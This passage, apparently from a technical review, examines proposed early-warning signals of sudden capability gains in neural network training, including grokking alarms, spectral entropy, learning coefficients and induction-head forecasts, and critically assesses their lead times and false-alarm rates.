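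The switch is sharp in large systems because the relative probability of two valleys depends exponentially on their difference in depth multiplied by the system size. If two equally wide valleys differ in depth by only 0.01, the deeper one is about 22,000 times as likely in a system of size 1,000.

Lavie and colleagues say that softmax attention gives "no precursor signal" and that the start of copying is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities". The second claim is too strong, because their own theory predicts the critical amount of data. For long sequences, this amount grows roughly as L(ln L)², where L is the sequence length, so going from 25 to 50 tokens should nearly triple the data needed. They also trained a separate network for each amount of data, so the jump they found is a difference between finished networks. Something measurable could still change inside a single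 network before it learns to copy.

Depth can also determine which kind of transition occurs. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, proved this for linear networks with weight decay. With one hidden layer, the transition is continuous and happens exactly where weight decay equals the strength of the signal, as in the two-weight network, but with two or more hidden layers it is discontinuous. They found the same pattern in experiments with nonlinear networks.

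Adding a third weight to the small example makes the reason clear. If all three weights are equal and their product should match s,

da/dt = sa² − a⁵ − λa

Close to a = 0, the terms with a² and a⁵ are negligible, so the restoring rate is always λ, however strong the signal s becomes. With λ = 0.1, a second stable state appears at about s = 0.31 and becomes the better of the two at about s = 0.36. A network at zero recovers from small disturbances at the rate 0.1 before and after both points. As s grows, only the push needed to carry the network over the rim changes. It gets smaller, because the rim moves from about a = 0.31 when s is 0.36 to about a = 0.10 when s is 1. The time at which the network learns therefore depends on the noise and on where the network started.

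When Ziyin and Ueda simulated noisy training from near zero, the loss of the deeper networks rose slightly and then dropped steeply. They interpret this as escape over a barrier. The rise is a possible warning sign, but it appears only once the escape is under way.

The same three-weight network would show slowing down in the opposite direction. If s falls slowly after the network has learned, the restoring rate of the learned state falls to zero as s approaches 0.31, where that state vanishes at a fold. Slowing down could thus be a warning of the loss of an ability but not of its arrival. *The Cavity Approach to Noisy Learning in Nonlinear Perceptrons* finds the same kind of delayed switch in a perceptron as weight decay changes. A state can survive after a better one has appeared and vanish only later, at what physicists call a spinodal point. A discontinuous transition therefore occurs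 without slowing down only if the system jumps before the old state vanishes or if the old state never vanishes.

Strictly speaking, these sharp distinctions hold only for infinitely large systems. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) reports that Sompolinsky and Opper, two of the physicists who predicted sharp transitions, expected them to be more gradual in real settings. The rule about depth also may not apply to language models, because each of their layers adds its result to its input, so a signal can bypass a layer that has learned nothing.

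### Minibatch noise and learning-rate schedules

Training programs usually estimate the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples, called a minibatch. The estimate differs a little from the slope for the full data, and these differences move the weights randomly. Farid explains that, near a minimum, this is the same kind of process described by the equation that early warning theory starts from. The ratio of the learning rate to the batch size acts as a temperature.

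The resemblance is only partial. Minibatch noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and its strength depends on where the weights are. Farid also cites research in which training settles into a cycle instead of at a point, and research in which rare, very large pushes dominate. Such a push might move a network out of a state in one jump, without the network first drifting towards the rim.

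Schedules cause a more practical problem. In a direction with curvature h, each step at learning rate η multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh and adds fresh noise, so

φ = 1 − ηh

Suppose h = 1 and the learning rate falls from 0.2 to 0.02, as it might towards the end of a run. The autocorrelation then rises from 0.8 to 0.98, which looks like a warning signal even though the valley has not changed. But the variance falls about elevenfold, so checking both statistics would expose the false alarm. Raising the learning rate at the start of a run has the opposite effects. Dividing the estimated restoring rate by the learning rate removes most of the distortion in this simple case, but the correction is harder to apply to optimisers that choose a different step size for each weight.

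Developers also have reasons to train close to a threshold unrelated to any particular ability. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) finds a low-temperature phase, in which small networks train well, and a high-temperature phase, in which their loss stays large. It recommends a ratio of learning rate to batch size just below the transition, where training is fast and still converges. Signs of instability in a well-tuned run may therefore come from being constantly near this transition.

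Many optimisers add momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) analyses physical systems with inertia and friction, which are a reasonable comparison for training with momentum. The autocorrelation of position is higher in these systems than in systems without inertia. With strong friction, it is close to 1 even far from the threshold, so it can rise only slightly. The autocorrelation of velocity does not approach 1; for example, it approaches 0.37 if friction is 1 and measurements are one time unit apart. By analogy, someone who monitors the size of the weight updates, which correspond to velocity, could miss a slowing that is visible in the weights.

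### Negative autocorrelation in the loss

Farid's measurements from November 2026 show that real training can be far from the standard picture. Farid trained a very small transformer on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before. Every step used the full data, so there was no minibatch noise. Farid repeated the training with 56 learning rates and three seeds, removed the slow trend from the last 400 loss values of each run, and measured the lag-1 autocorrelation of what remained.

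| Learning rate | Median lag-1 autocorrelation, range over three seeds |
|---|---|
| Ten smallest values | −0.99 to −0.97 |
| 0.05 to 0.3 | −0.95 to −0.92 |
| 0.3 to 1 | −0.74 to −0.68 |
| 1 and above | −0.66 to −0.32 |

No restoring rate α gives a negative φ, because the standard formula, φ = e^(−αΔ), describes a system that returns to rest without crossing to the other side. Gradient descent takes finite steps and can overshoot. When ηh is greater than 1, the multiplier 1 − ηh is negative and each step moves the weights to the opposite side of the valley. When ηh reaches 2, the multiplier is −1 and the overshoots no longer shrink.

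Researchers call this limit the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the steepest curvature of a network tends to rise during full-batch training until it reaches 2/η, then stays near that value while the loss keeps falling. In Farid's 144 successful runs, the final curvature was typically 7 per cent above the limit. So disturbances in the steepest directions barely die away for much of the run, whether or not an ability is about to appear.

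The table also shows autocorrelation rising from −0.99 to −0.32 as the learning rate increases towards the point where training fails. This happens because a regular alternation becomes irregular, not because the network recovers more slowly, so anyone who looks only for rising autocorrelation could misread it. The values also come from separate runs, so the table does not show how autocorrelation changes before an event in one run. Farid lists as an open problem whether variance and autocorrelation rise before grokking, before induction heads form, or before the loss spikes.

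Instability of this kind is one possible cause of loss spikes, which are sudden, usually temporary increases in the loss. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) tests warnings of such spikes in small transformers that learn addition modulo 97. A warning based on the standard deviation of the detrended loss preceded 22 of 23 spikes. One based on the minimum loss preceded all 23, so the fluctuations predicted spikes no better than the level of the loss did. These results concern a training failure and do not imply that the same statistics would rise before a gain in ability.

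### Signs of instability inside a network

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes an internal quantity that does pass through a bifurcation. Yang attaches a probe to a network, consisting of a set of movable cluster centres that try to describe the network's internal activity. At first, all the centres sit together at the average. They separate when the probe's precision, β, exceeds a critical value

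β_c = 1/(variance of the activity in its widest direction)

If that variance is 4, for instance, the critical precision is 0.25. The critical precision falls as a network learns to spread its internal activity more widely, so it and the probe's precision can move towards each other. When they cross, the pull that holds the centres together falls to zero, as in the two-weight network.

The probe does lose stability, but it has no influence on the network's training, so the network need not become unstable at the same time. Yang also stresses that the visible change can come much later, by thousands of steps in some grokking runs, and that the delay depends on weight decay and noise. An early crossing is therefore a poor guide to when the change will happen.

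Yang's clearest result concerns sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break down a language model's internal activity into simpler features. After 1,000 of 20,000 training steps, Yang ranked the features by purity, or how consistently each responded to a single part of speech. By the end of training, the features ranked in the top tenth had an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 expected by chance. Rankings made before the bifurcation had almost no predictive value, so the method helps predict which features will be easy to interpret, but only after the bifurcation has begun.

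Some research uses the term "critical point" for a different kind of stability. Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, tested whether a small change in the input fades or grows as it passes through the layers of 80 image-recognition models. At the critical point, the change neither fades nor grows. More accurate models were closer to that point, and over the past decade new models had tended to be closer to it than earlier ones.

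This describes how signals travel through a trained network with fixed weights, so it is not evidence that the weights are about to shift during training. If good networks normally operate near this critical point, closeness to it cannot serve as a warning either. Farid measured a related quantity in Pythia-70M, a small language model with public checkpoints. Averaged over the layers, small changes grew as they passed through the network. The amount of growth stabilised within the first 3 per cent of training, so it is unlikely to have given warning of abilities that formed later.

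The local learning coefficient is more closely tied to the shape of the loss around the current weights. The nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the current loss form a region. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε^c, where c is the coefficient. A low coefficient means that many changes to the weights barely affect the loss, and in this sense the solution is simple. In the two-weight network, c is 1 at an ordinary resting state but 0.75 exactly at the bifurcation, where the loss valley has flattened in one direction. The coefficient can therefore respond to the same flattening that causes critical slowing down.

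Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used the coefficient to study how transformers change strategy during training. They trained the networks to infer linear rules from examples, drawing the rules from a fixed set. When the set was of intermediate size, the networks first approached a general method that works for any linear rule, and later specialised in the rules in the set. Measurements of the coefficient supported the explanation that training first favours a simple solution and later a more complicated but more accurate one.

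In the underlying theory, the preferred solution is the one with the lowest nL + c ln n, where n is the number of examples, L is the solution's loss and c is its coefficient. Suppose a complicated solution has a loss that is 0.01 lower than a simple one's but a coefficient that is 10 higher. The simple solution is preferred up to about 9,100 examples, and the complicated one after that. As in other discontinuous transitions, the preferred solution changes while the simple solution's coefficient stays the same.

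Carroll and colleagues also cite two 2024 studies that used the same theory to detect when internal structures such as induction circuits formed in small language models. The coefficient is therefore a promising way to divide a training run into stages without knowing beforehand what the network will learn. Detecting a stage only requires the coefficient to change as the structure forms, but a warning would require it to change earlier.

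## Signals measured before grokking and jumps in reasoning

Several quantities inside small networks change before grokking, sometimes tens of thousands of steps earlier. Few researchers have checked whether the same quantities stay steady in networks that never grok, and the results are mostly discouraging.

Early studies used only the loss curve. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), Notsawo and colleagues searched for oscillations in the loss during the first few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training examples). They split the curve into waves of different frequencies and measured the strength of the slow ones. When these oscillations appeared early, the network was likely to grok if trained for much longer. They wanted to find settings that lead to grokking without completing full training runs, so their method predicts whether a network will grok, but not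 when. Later researchers have mostly used gradients and internal activity.

### Two training steps in both orders

To measure the commutator defect, a network takes one training step on batch A and then one on batch B, then returns to its starting weights and takes the steps in the opposite order. Both orders produce the same final weights if the slope of the loss is constant nearby. If the loss surface curves, the first step changes the slope at which the second begins, so the final weights usually differ.

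Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, divides the distance between the two endpoints by the lengths of the two steps:

defect = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB is the weights after A and then B, and θ_BA is the weights after B and then A. The gradients g_A and g_B are the slopes of the loss for each batch at the starting weights, η is the step size (0.001), and the double bars mean length. Xu takes the median over five random pairs of batches. Each pair needs four gradient calculations, so measuring the defect every 100 steps adds roughly a fifth to the computation needed for training.

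The baseline is the median of the first three measurements. An alarm sounds when the defect first exceeds both 20 and ten times this baseline.

Xu interprets a rising defect as growing curvature, but the defect can also rise because the gradients shrink. For small steps, the distance between the endpoints is about η²‖K_B g_A − K_A g_B‖, where K_A and K_B describe the curvature for each batch. Each term contains one gradient, but the defect divides this distance by the product of both gradients' sizes. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and its loss is a parabola with its minimum at w = 0 for batch A and w = 1 for batch B. The defect is then 1/(|w| × |w − 1|), whatever the curvature. It rises 55-fold, from 0.009 at w = 11 to 0.5 at w = 2, although the curvature is constant. A network that is memorising its training examples also moves towards weights where the gradients are small, so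 an early alarm may partly reflect memorisation.

### Lead times on three kinds of task

Xu tested the alarm on two tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Dyck, a network trained on only 50 strings of brackets gives the nesting depth at each point in a string. A run counted as grokked once test accuracy stayed at 98 per cent or more for three consecutive evaluations.

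On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked. The alarm preceded grokking in 11 of them, by 800 to 112,000 steps, and never sounded in the remaining run. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs grokked, and the alarm preceded grokking in all 15, by 200 to 65,000 steps. The longest lead times came at the lowest learning rates, where training is slower overall.

In an earlier set of experiments, reported in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained networks on six modular arithmetic operations, four of which led to grokking. At the standard learning rate, the alarm preceded grokking by 600 to 1,600 steps in all 12 runs on those four operations. Xu then trained on the same four operations at six learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, but only 43 had an alarm that could be included in the analysis of lead times. At the highest rates, grokking came so quickly that the alarm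 coincided with it.

Some of the lead time on SCAN and Dyck comes from the strict definition of grokking. At a learning rate of 0.001, the three Dyck runs had lead times of 2,700 to 7,300 steps. When Xu dated grokking from the first step with 95 per cent accuracy, the lead times for the same seeds fell to between 400 and 1,200 steps. In a run at the highest learning rate, the alarm sounded at step 900, just as accuracy first passed 98 per cent, but accuracy kept dropping back until step 11,900. Xu counts this as 11,000 steps of warning, although the network could already do the task, though unreliably, at step 900.

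The time of the alarm is also a poor guide to the time of grokking, as these Dyck runs show.

| Learning rate | Seed | Alarm (step) | Grokking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 137 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
| 0.0001 | 2024 | 9,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.0001 | 42 | 13,500 | 29,000 |
| 0.001 | 42 | 200 | 2,900 |
| 0.001 | 137 | 200 | 4,400 |
| 0.001 | 2024 | 200 | 7,500 |

At the lower learning rate, the run with the earliest alarm grokked last. At the higher rate, every alarm came at step 200. Measurements were taken every 100 steps, and the one at step 200 was among the three used to set the baseline, so the alarms could hardly have come earlier.

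### Why the lead time grows faster than the run

Xu fits a power law in which the lead time is proportional to t^α, where t is the step at which the network groks. The exponent α is 1.18 on SCAN, 1.13 on Dyck and 1.27 on modular arithmetic. Because all three exceed 1, the lead time is a larger share of the run when grokking comes later. Xu suggests that this is a universal property of grokking.

An alarm that ignored the network would give the same result. Suppose it always sounds at step c, so the lead time is t − c. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the slope of the lead time against t is

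t/(t − c)

This is always above 1. With c = 1,000, it is 2 for a run that groks at step 2,000, 1.11 for one that groks at step 10,000, and 1.01 for one that groks at step 100,000. A straight line through runs of different lengths will have a slope in between.

The SCAN alarms came at close to a fixed step, between 700 and 3,000, while grokking came anywhere from step 1,700 to step 115,000. Moving all 11 alarms to step 1,000 and repeating the fit gives nearly the same law. The exponent is 1.21 and the R², the share of the variation that the fit accounts for, is 0.985. Xu's real alarms give 1.18 and 0.990.

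The fitted law also fails within Xu's own data. For the slowest SCAN run, which grokked at step 115,000, it gives a lead time of about 139,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training. No law with an exponent above 1 can hold indefinitely, because the lead time can't be longer than the run. The law is also hard to use for forecasting, since calculating the lead time requires t, which is what the forecaster wants to know. The forecaster can't reliably work back from the alarm to t either, because an alarm at step 2,000 fits the SCAN law equally well with grokking at about step 8,000 or 24,000.

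The alarm does not sound at a fixed step, so something in the network clearly affects its timing. In a much slower set-up for modular arithmetic, with weaker weight decay and an extra layer, it sounded at about step 185,000 in a run that grokked at about step 585,000. But an alarm whose timing grows more slowly than t also produces an exponent above 1, so the exponent is not evidence that the defect tracks the approach of grokking.

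### Alarms in networks that never grok

Two of the six arithmetic operations, a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab, never led to grokking, so they can be used to test for false alarms. Xu reports that the defect in these runs grew to between 30 and 50 times its baseline. This is more than the tenfold rise the alarm requires, so whether the alarm would go off depends on whether the defect also reached the floor of 20. A 30-fold rise from a baseline of 1 would be enough, but a 50-fold rise from a baseline of 0.3 would only reach 15.

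Xu gives neither the baselines nor a count of alarms for these runs, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. But Xu describes the onset of defect growth as "necessary but not sufficient" for grokking, which suggests that there were at least some false alarms.

A higher threshold might better separate runs that grok from runs that don't. The defect never grew more than 47-fold on the two operations that failed, and it grew at least 513-fold in the runs that grokked. But the early parts of the curves overlap, so a threshold of, say, 100 times the baseline would give a later warning, and Xu does not report how much lead time would remain. A higher threshold could also still give false alarms. When Xu trained networks on the four successful operations without weight decay, the defect accelerated comparably but the networks did not generalise.

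Xu reports "no false positives" for SCAN and Dyck, but this means only that none of six control runs without weight decay grokked. Xu does not say how many of those runs set off the alarm. Each task also had one run with normal weight decay that failed to grok, and Xu gives no alarm data for those two runs.

Another of Xu's indicators has better controls. For networks trained on modular arithmetic, Xu identified the main directions of the ten most recent weight changes and measured the gap between the squared strengths of the second and third strongest. This gap fell 15-fold to 111-fold by the time of grokking in all 12 runs with weight decay. It fell in only one of 12 matching runs without weight decay, and that network also grokked, at step 41,700.

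This is encouraging, but weight decay itself might cause the fall. Xu also compared each run's peak with its value at the moment of grokking, which an observer could not know in advance. A fairer test would use the two operations that never grokked despite weight decay.

Another internal change appeared before grokking on one task but after it on two others. On modular arithmetic, one direction came to dominate the attention weights shortly before grokking, at step 2,800 in a run that grokked at step 3,100. On SCAN and Dyck, Xu found the same change only after grokking, so an alarm calibrated on arithmetic would have missed both transitions.

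### Changing the defect on purpose

Xu also intervened in training to see whether the defect helps cause grokking. One intervention weakened any movement of the weights outside the main directions they had followed in an earlier run. This delayed grokking on all three tasks, and completely blocking such movement prevented grokking on modular arithmetic. Confining the weights to the same number of random directions also prevented it, but weakening movement outside random directions made almost no difference.

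Pushing the weights in the direction of the defect had no effect on modular arithmetic, made grokking on Dyck happen at about step 1,500 instead of about step 2,900, and stopped the SCAN network from grokking within its allotted time.

Xu reports that adding noise at right angles to the gradient made grokking on SCAN 32 per cent faster than in the fastest ordinary run, but the step counts, about 8,500 with noise and 9,500 without, give only 11 per cent. Elsewhere in the same study, three ordinary SCAN runs at the same learning rate grokked sooner than the run with noise, between steps 6,500 and 7,200.

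An indicator can give useful warning of an event without causing it, as a falling barometer does before a storm. These mixed results therefore weaken Xu's causal explanation more than they weaken the alarm. The alarm's main problem is that there is no count of its false alarms.

### Spectral entropy and an accelerating approach

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how many directions a network uses in its internal activity. They record the activity just before the output layer on 512 training examples and calculate the share of its variance, p_k, that lies in each independent direction. The spectral entropy is

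entropy = −(sum of p_k ln p_k) / ln d

where d is the number of dimensions, 128 in their networks. It is 1 if the variance is spread evenly over all 128 directions and 0 if it lies in only one.

One-layer networks were trained on addition modulo 97 with ten seeds. Grokking came at about step 14,400 on average. Entropy fell from about 0.78 at the start of training to an average of 0.609 at grokking, which is equivalent to going from an even spread over 44 directions to an even spread over 19.

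Truong and colleagues averaged the entropy of their runs at the moment of grokking and got 0.609. They treat this average as a critical threshold that every run crosses before grokking, but some runs must have been above it when they grokked. In a five-seed repeat, three runs grokked at entropies of 0.617, 0.621 and 0.654. Since entropy falls steadily before grokking, those runs had not yet reached 0.609.

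The average lead time of 1,020 steps comes from a separate rule, which counts a fall of more than 0.05 within 1,000 steps as a warning. Such a fall preceded grokking in all ten runs, but the average lead time was only about 7 per cent of the average run.

Truong and colleagues also fit a formula to the time left until grokking:

remaining time = 245,000 × gap^1.65

The gap is the current entropy minus 0.609. They call the exponent "consistent with a critical-slowing-down picture", but an exponent above 1 means the gap closes faster as it gets smaller. The formula gives these values.

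| Steps until grokking | Gap | Fall in the gap per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 0.161 | 0.008 |
| 6,000 | 0.106 | 0.011 |
| 3,000 | 0.069 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.036 | 0.022 |

Each time the gap halves, it closes about 1.6 times as fast. The gap would close at a constant speed if the exponent were 1, and would close more slowly as it shrank only if the exponent were below 1.

An accelerating approach doesn't rule out critical slowing down either. Near a fold, the gap between the resting state and its position at the threshold shrinks as √|p|, where p is the outside condition measured from its threshold value. If p changes steadily, the remaining time is proportional to the gap squared, so the approach accelerates even as recovery slows. Evidence of slowing would have to come from fluctuations in the entropy or from its recovery after a disturbance, and Truong and colleagues report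 neither.

The formula has an R² of 0.54 on more than 1,400 measurements, all from the same ten runs. Its typical error is about 3,000 steps. Grokking times appear to vary by about 4,000 steps between seeds, so always predicting the average, without using entropy, would give errors only about a third larger.

Two other figures make the forecasts look better than they are. The average error of 4.1 per cent applies just before grokking, when simply forecasting that it is about to happen would be accurate. The average advance warning of 12,370 steps is counted from the first forecast within 20 per cent of the right answer, but nobody can tell at the time that a forecast is that close.

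The rule for a rapid fall in entropy did poorly on other networks. All ten networks trained to combine rearrangements of five objects grokked, but the rule gave advance warning in only five. In a simpler network without attention, trained on addition modulo 41, the fall was a false alarm. The network memorised its examples and its entropy dropped sharply from 0.76 to 0.15, but it had still not grokked after 80,000 steps.

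Truong and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Networks that grok modular addition represent numbers as waves, and their activity becomes more wave-like as entropy falls. This never happened in the simpler network, so checking for waves would have exposed the false alarm, but that check requires knowing what the solution looks like.

They also tried to prevent the entropy from falling by mixing a tenth of another example's activity into each example. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps on average. They say the mixing kept entropy from falling below the threshold. But all ten networks eventually grokked, which is hard to reconcile with their view that grokking requires this fall.

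### Avalanches in the gradients

In *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers*, Wang (2026) applies a model of earthquakes to neural networks. Wang places a network's parameters on a random graph and marks the tenth with the largest gradients as active. Each active parameter passes 30 per cent of its gradient to its neighbours, which may make them active too. The size of the avalanche is the number of such events over up to 20 rounds.

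Wang then compares networks of different widths. If the largest avalanche grows in proportion to N^D, where N is the number of parameters, D describes how far disturbances spread. Unstructured random gradients give D = 1, so doubling the number of parameters doubles the size of the largest avalanche.

On addition modulo 59, D averaged 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 after, crossing 1 at about the moment of grokking. On XOR, a task with only four possible inputs, D instead rose above 1 as the network abruptly learned the answers. XOR has no unseen examples, so this was not grokking in the usual sense.

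The crossing coincides with the jump, so it gives no warning. It also appears only after Wang rescales each run's training time by the time at which that run grokked.

Wang does find an earlier difference: at epoch 100, D was about 1.02 in networks that grokked and 1.75 in those that did not. Wang says the groups separate 100 to 200 epochs before grokking. D stayed above 1 throughout the runs without grokking. Most of this research lacks a comparison with such runs.

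However, a monitor could not use this difference to assess a single run, because D comes from a fit across networks of several widths. Wang also had to know which runs would grok before sorting them into groups, much as the ecologists studied only lakes that had tipped. The group that grokked contained six chosen widths, while the other included every available width, so width might account for some of the difference. Networks in the study grokked between epoch 29 and epoch 3,000, so some may already have grokked by epoch 100.

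### Representation collapse across model sizes

All these studies used networks of one size or one narrow task at a time. Billa (2026), in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, trained networks of five sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million parameters, on eight tasks at once. The tasks ranged from copying digits to multiplication, each at three levels of difficulty. Across the five sizes, this gave 120 events at known points in training. An ability counted as present once accuracy stayed above 10 per cent for five checkpoints in a row.

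Billa's main indicator, RankMe, is the effective number of directions in the network's activity on a given task. It fell sharply during the first 200 training steps in every network and on every task. On modular arithmetic, it dropped to about two regardless of network size. The hardest multiplication problems became solvable only between steps 40,000 and 56,000, so the collapse came before this gain, but any other change at the start of training would have too.

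Billa therefore also tested whether later changes in RankMe usually came before changes in performance. For the four hard tasks, they came first in every case in the two smallest networks and in 75 per cent of cases in the next two sizes. Across all tasks in the smallest network, the median lead was about 700 steps. Every network eventually learned every task, so these runs cannot show how often RankMe changes when no ability follows.

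The local learning coefficient, which measures how simple a solution is, did worse. Researchers had previously found that it changed before a language model's behaviour did. In Billa's smallest network, it changed at the same time as the ability in 23 of 24 cases and afterwards in the other, so it was a good marker of the event but gave no advance warning.

RankMe was also poor at predicting which ability would come next. Its value at the early low point separated easy tasks from hard ones, but one can do that from the task names alone. For pairs of easy tasks, it gave the right order 27 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When two tasks swapped order between network sizes, RankMe predicted the direction of the swap in only 26 per cent of cases. Billa states that the measurements are not a prediction tool.

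The pattern weakened further in the Pythia language models. RankMe again collapsed early, but in the 160-million-parameter model its later changes came after the changes in performance, and in the 410-million-parameter model the results were mixed. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, nothing distinctive happened around step 65,000, when the model's arithmetic is known to change abruptly. Billa suggests that no single ability leaves a clear trace because ordinary text teaches many at once. The tests also had few questions, only 16 for one ability, which makes the measurements noisy.

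### Jumps on single problems in reinforcement learning

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models to reason. The model writes out a solution, and a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Performance on a single problem can change quickly during this training.

Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through such training. At first its rewards rose quickly and its correct answers got shorter. Then the rewards rose more slowly and those answers grew longer. Hu and colleagues explain this with a network of reasoning steps shared across problems. In their account, the model first finds separate routes to the answers. When two routes meet at a shared step but must continue differently, training strengthens one and weakens the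 other, so accuracy on some problems rises and later falls.

Briefly training the model at the turning point on its own correct solutions improved its later results, especially when it had many attempts at each problem. The same training at step 400 caused a sudden loss of ability. The turning point comes after the fastest gains, so it cannot be used to predict them.

Hu and colleagues also studied a much smaller network that learned to solve a sliding puzzle. They counted how many different sequences of moves led the network to behave identically from then on. The share of such duplicates fell sharply while the network was learning fastest, again coinciding with the jump, and later recovered.

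The variance of reward over repeated attempts, though easy to compute, is a poor early warning signal for a jump on a single problem. If a model solves the problem with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5 and the jump is already half over. While p is small, the variance almost equals p (0.0099 when p is 0.01), so it adds no information beyond the success rate. The same peak also appears when the model learns the problem slowly or forgets it.

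## Forecasting when an ability will appear in a training run

In small language models, an alarm can signal that induction heads are about to form when about five-sixths of the time before they form has passed. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested such alarms on 118 language-model runs, including 33 in which induction heads could not form. Those 33 runs give a count of false alarms, which most of the grokking studies lack.

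### What counts as a forecast

Howe decided how to score an alarm before running the main tests. Howe counts an ability as having arrived when a behavioural score first passes a fixed threshold. Howe had earlier set the threshold at half of each run's maximum score, but a single extreme reading late in a run can change that threshold, and the maximum is unknown until training ends.

The forecaster sees only the measurements made so far and may raise only one alarm per run, so it can't keep raising alarms until one happens to be right. The lead time is the number of training steps between the alarm and when the ability appears. An alarm raised after the ability appears has no lead time. If the ability appears without an alarm, the run counts as a miss.

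The alarm is allowed to go off in at most 5 per cent of the runs that never acquire the ability. Howe chose thresholds on one set of runs and scored them on another. Each set included at least five runs that never acquired the ability. With so few of these runs, a single false alarm exceeds the 5 per cent limit.

A run can lack the ability because training stopped too soon, because the network learned the wrong structure, or because Howe made the ability impossible to learn. If training stopped too soon, an alarm may be correct, because the ability might have appeared with more training. The other two kinds of run are therefore a better test for false alarms. In the blind tests, Howe published every constant before training the new networks and scored the networks once. No outside body held the plans, but the public code repository shows when Howe filed them.

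### Grokking alarms that depended on the training recipe

Howe first applied these rules to 466 existing grokking runs, in which networks learned modular arithmetic or handwritten digits. In some runs, interventions changed the time of grokking by up to a hundredfold. One intervention held the weight norm, the overall size of the weights, at a chosen value. Another added a loss term that pushed the network to represent inputs similarly when the task treats them as equivalent.

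The added term can also lead a network to learn the wrong structure. Howe (2026), in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, used it to group numbers by size, which doesn't help with modular arithmetic. Of the 15 networks trained this way, 1 generalised, and none of the 20 given random groups did. The networks that failed are a hard test for a warning signal, because their internal activity becomes organised without leading to the ability.

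In networks trained on handwritten digits, an alarm that combined several measurements gave a median of 10,400 steps' warning of grokking on new seeds, or 60 per cent of the delay before grokking. It raised no false alarms on networks with the wrong structure. On fresh runs, some with the norm held at a new value, the median warning was 18,000 steps.

The combined alarm failed when Howe fitted it to ordinary runs and tested it on runs with interventions. In ordinary runs, the weight norm is a good guide to how close a network is to grokking, so it helps suppress false alarms. But the interventions held the norm at values where ordinary networks never generalise, and the networks in those runs grokked anyway. An alarm based only on the norm also failed, with a median lead time of zero.

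A simpler probe of what the network's representations contained still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning, though it was prone to false alarms on other data. Howe combined the probe with limits on the norm, taken from earlier experiments on what causes the delay, and got 12,400 steps of warning. Those limits were more reliable than limits fitted to past runs.

No alarm stayed within the 5 per cent cap on modular arithmetic. Networks that had learned the wrong structure showed more apparent progress than successful networks showed before grokking.

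A spectral signal that did not need the correct answers looked best at first, with 34,200 steps' notice. In a preplanned confirmation test, it raised false alarms on new networks with the wrong structure. Howe found that it had mostly been detecting the intervention rather than the approach of grokking. Of the study's signals, it comes closest to the general-purpose warning ecologists look for, because it requires no knowledge of what the network is about to learn.

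### The previous-token head as an alarm

For language models, Howe used a signal tied to a known mechanism. An induction head relies on an earlier head, called a previous-token head, that records at each token which token came before it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* divides the circuit into five computations, two of which the previous-token head performs. Howe's method gives a warning when this head forms.

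Howe trained 30 two-layer networks, differing only in seed, on an artificial language. Its sequences repeated at varying distances, so a network could not simply copy from a fixed position. The ability counted as present once, at two evaluations in a row, a network's predictions were at least 2 nats better for sequences it had seen before. A 2-nat improvement means giving the correct token about 7.4 times as much probability. The alarm went off when the first layer's previous-token score reached 0.10, roughly equivalent to a head placing a tenth of its attention on the preceding token.

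The networks acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a median of 975 steps after their alarms sounded. They acquired it in nearly the same order as their alarms sounded (rank correlation 0.977).

A training-loss threshold, which Howe chose with hindsight to perform as well as possible, had the same rank correlation. But its median lead was only 50 steps, and in the worst case the alarm came 25 steps after the jump, so it was detecting the jump as it happened. Howe had planned to compare the two alarms by rank correlation alone, which would have made them look equally good.

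Howe then forecast that the event would occur 975 steps after the alarm. Howe used 15 of the runs to measure the error in such forecasts, and chose an interval that should contain the event 90 per cent of the time. The interval was 300 steps wide and contained the event in all 15 remaining runs.

The runs differed so little that a simple guess would also have done fairly well. Someone who always predicted step 6,525, the middle of the range, would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. The alarm reduces that error to about 150 steps, a real improvement on a guess that was already fairly accurate.

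Howe also trained 15 comparison runs in which induction heads were blocked from forming. Ten used the same language without repetition, so there was nothing for an induction head to learn, and five used one-layer networks, which cannot form the circuit. None set off the alarm. Without repeats, the next token in this language depends only on the current one, so the networks had no use for the token before it. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition and cause false alarms.

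### Blind tests and a forecast worked through

Howe then tested the same rule, unchanged, on networks with new settings. In one test, the networks were wider and the text repeated less often, and the 300-step interval contained the event in all 10 runs. In another, the language was new, and the interval contained the event in 9 of 10 runs. Each test had three blocked runs, and none set off the alarm.

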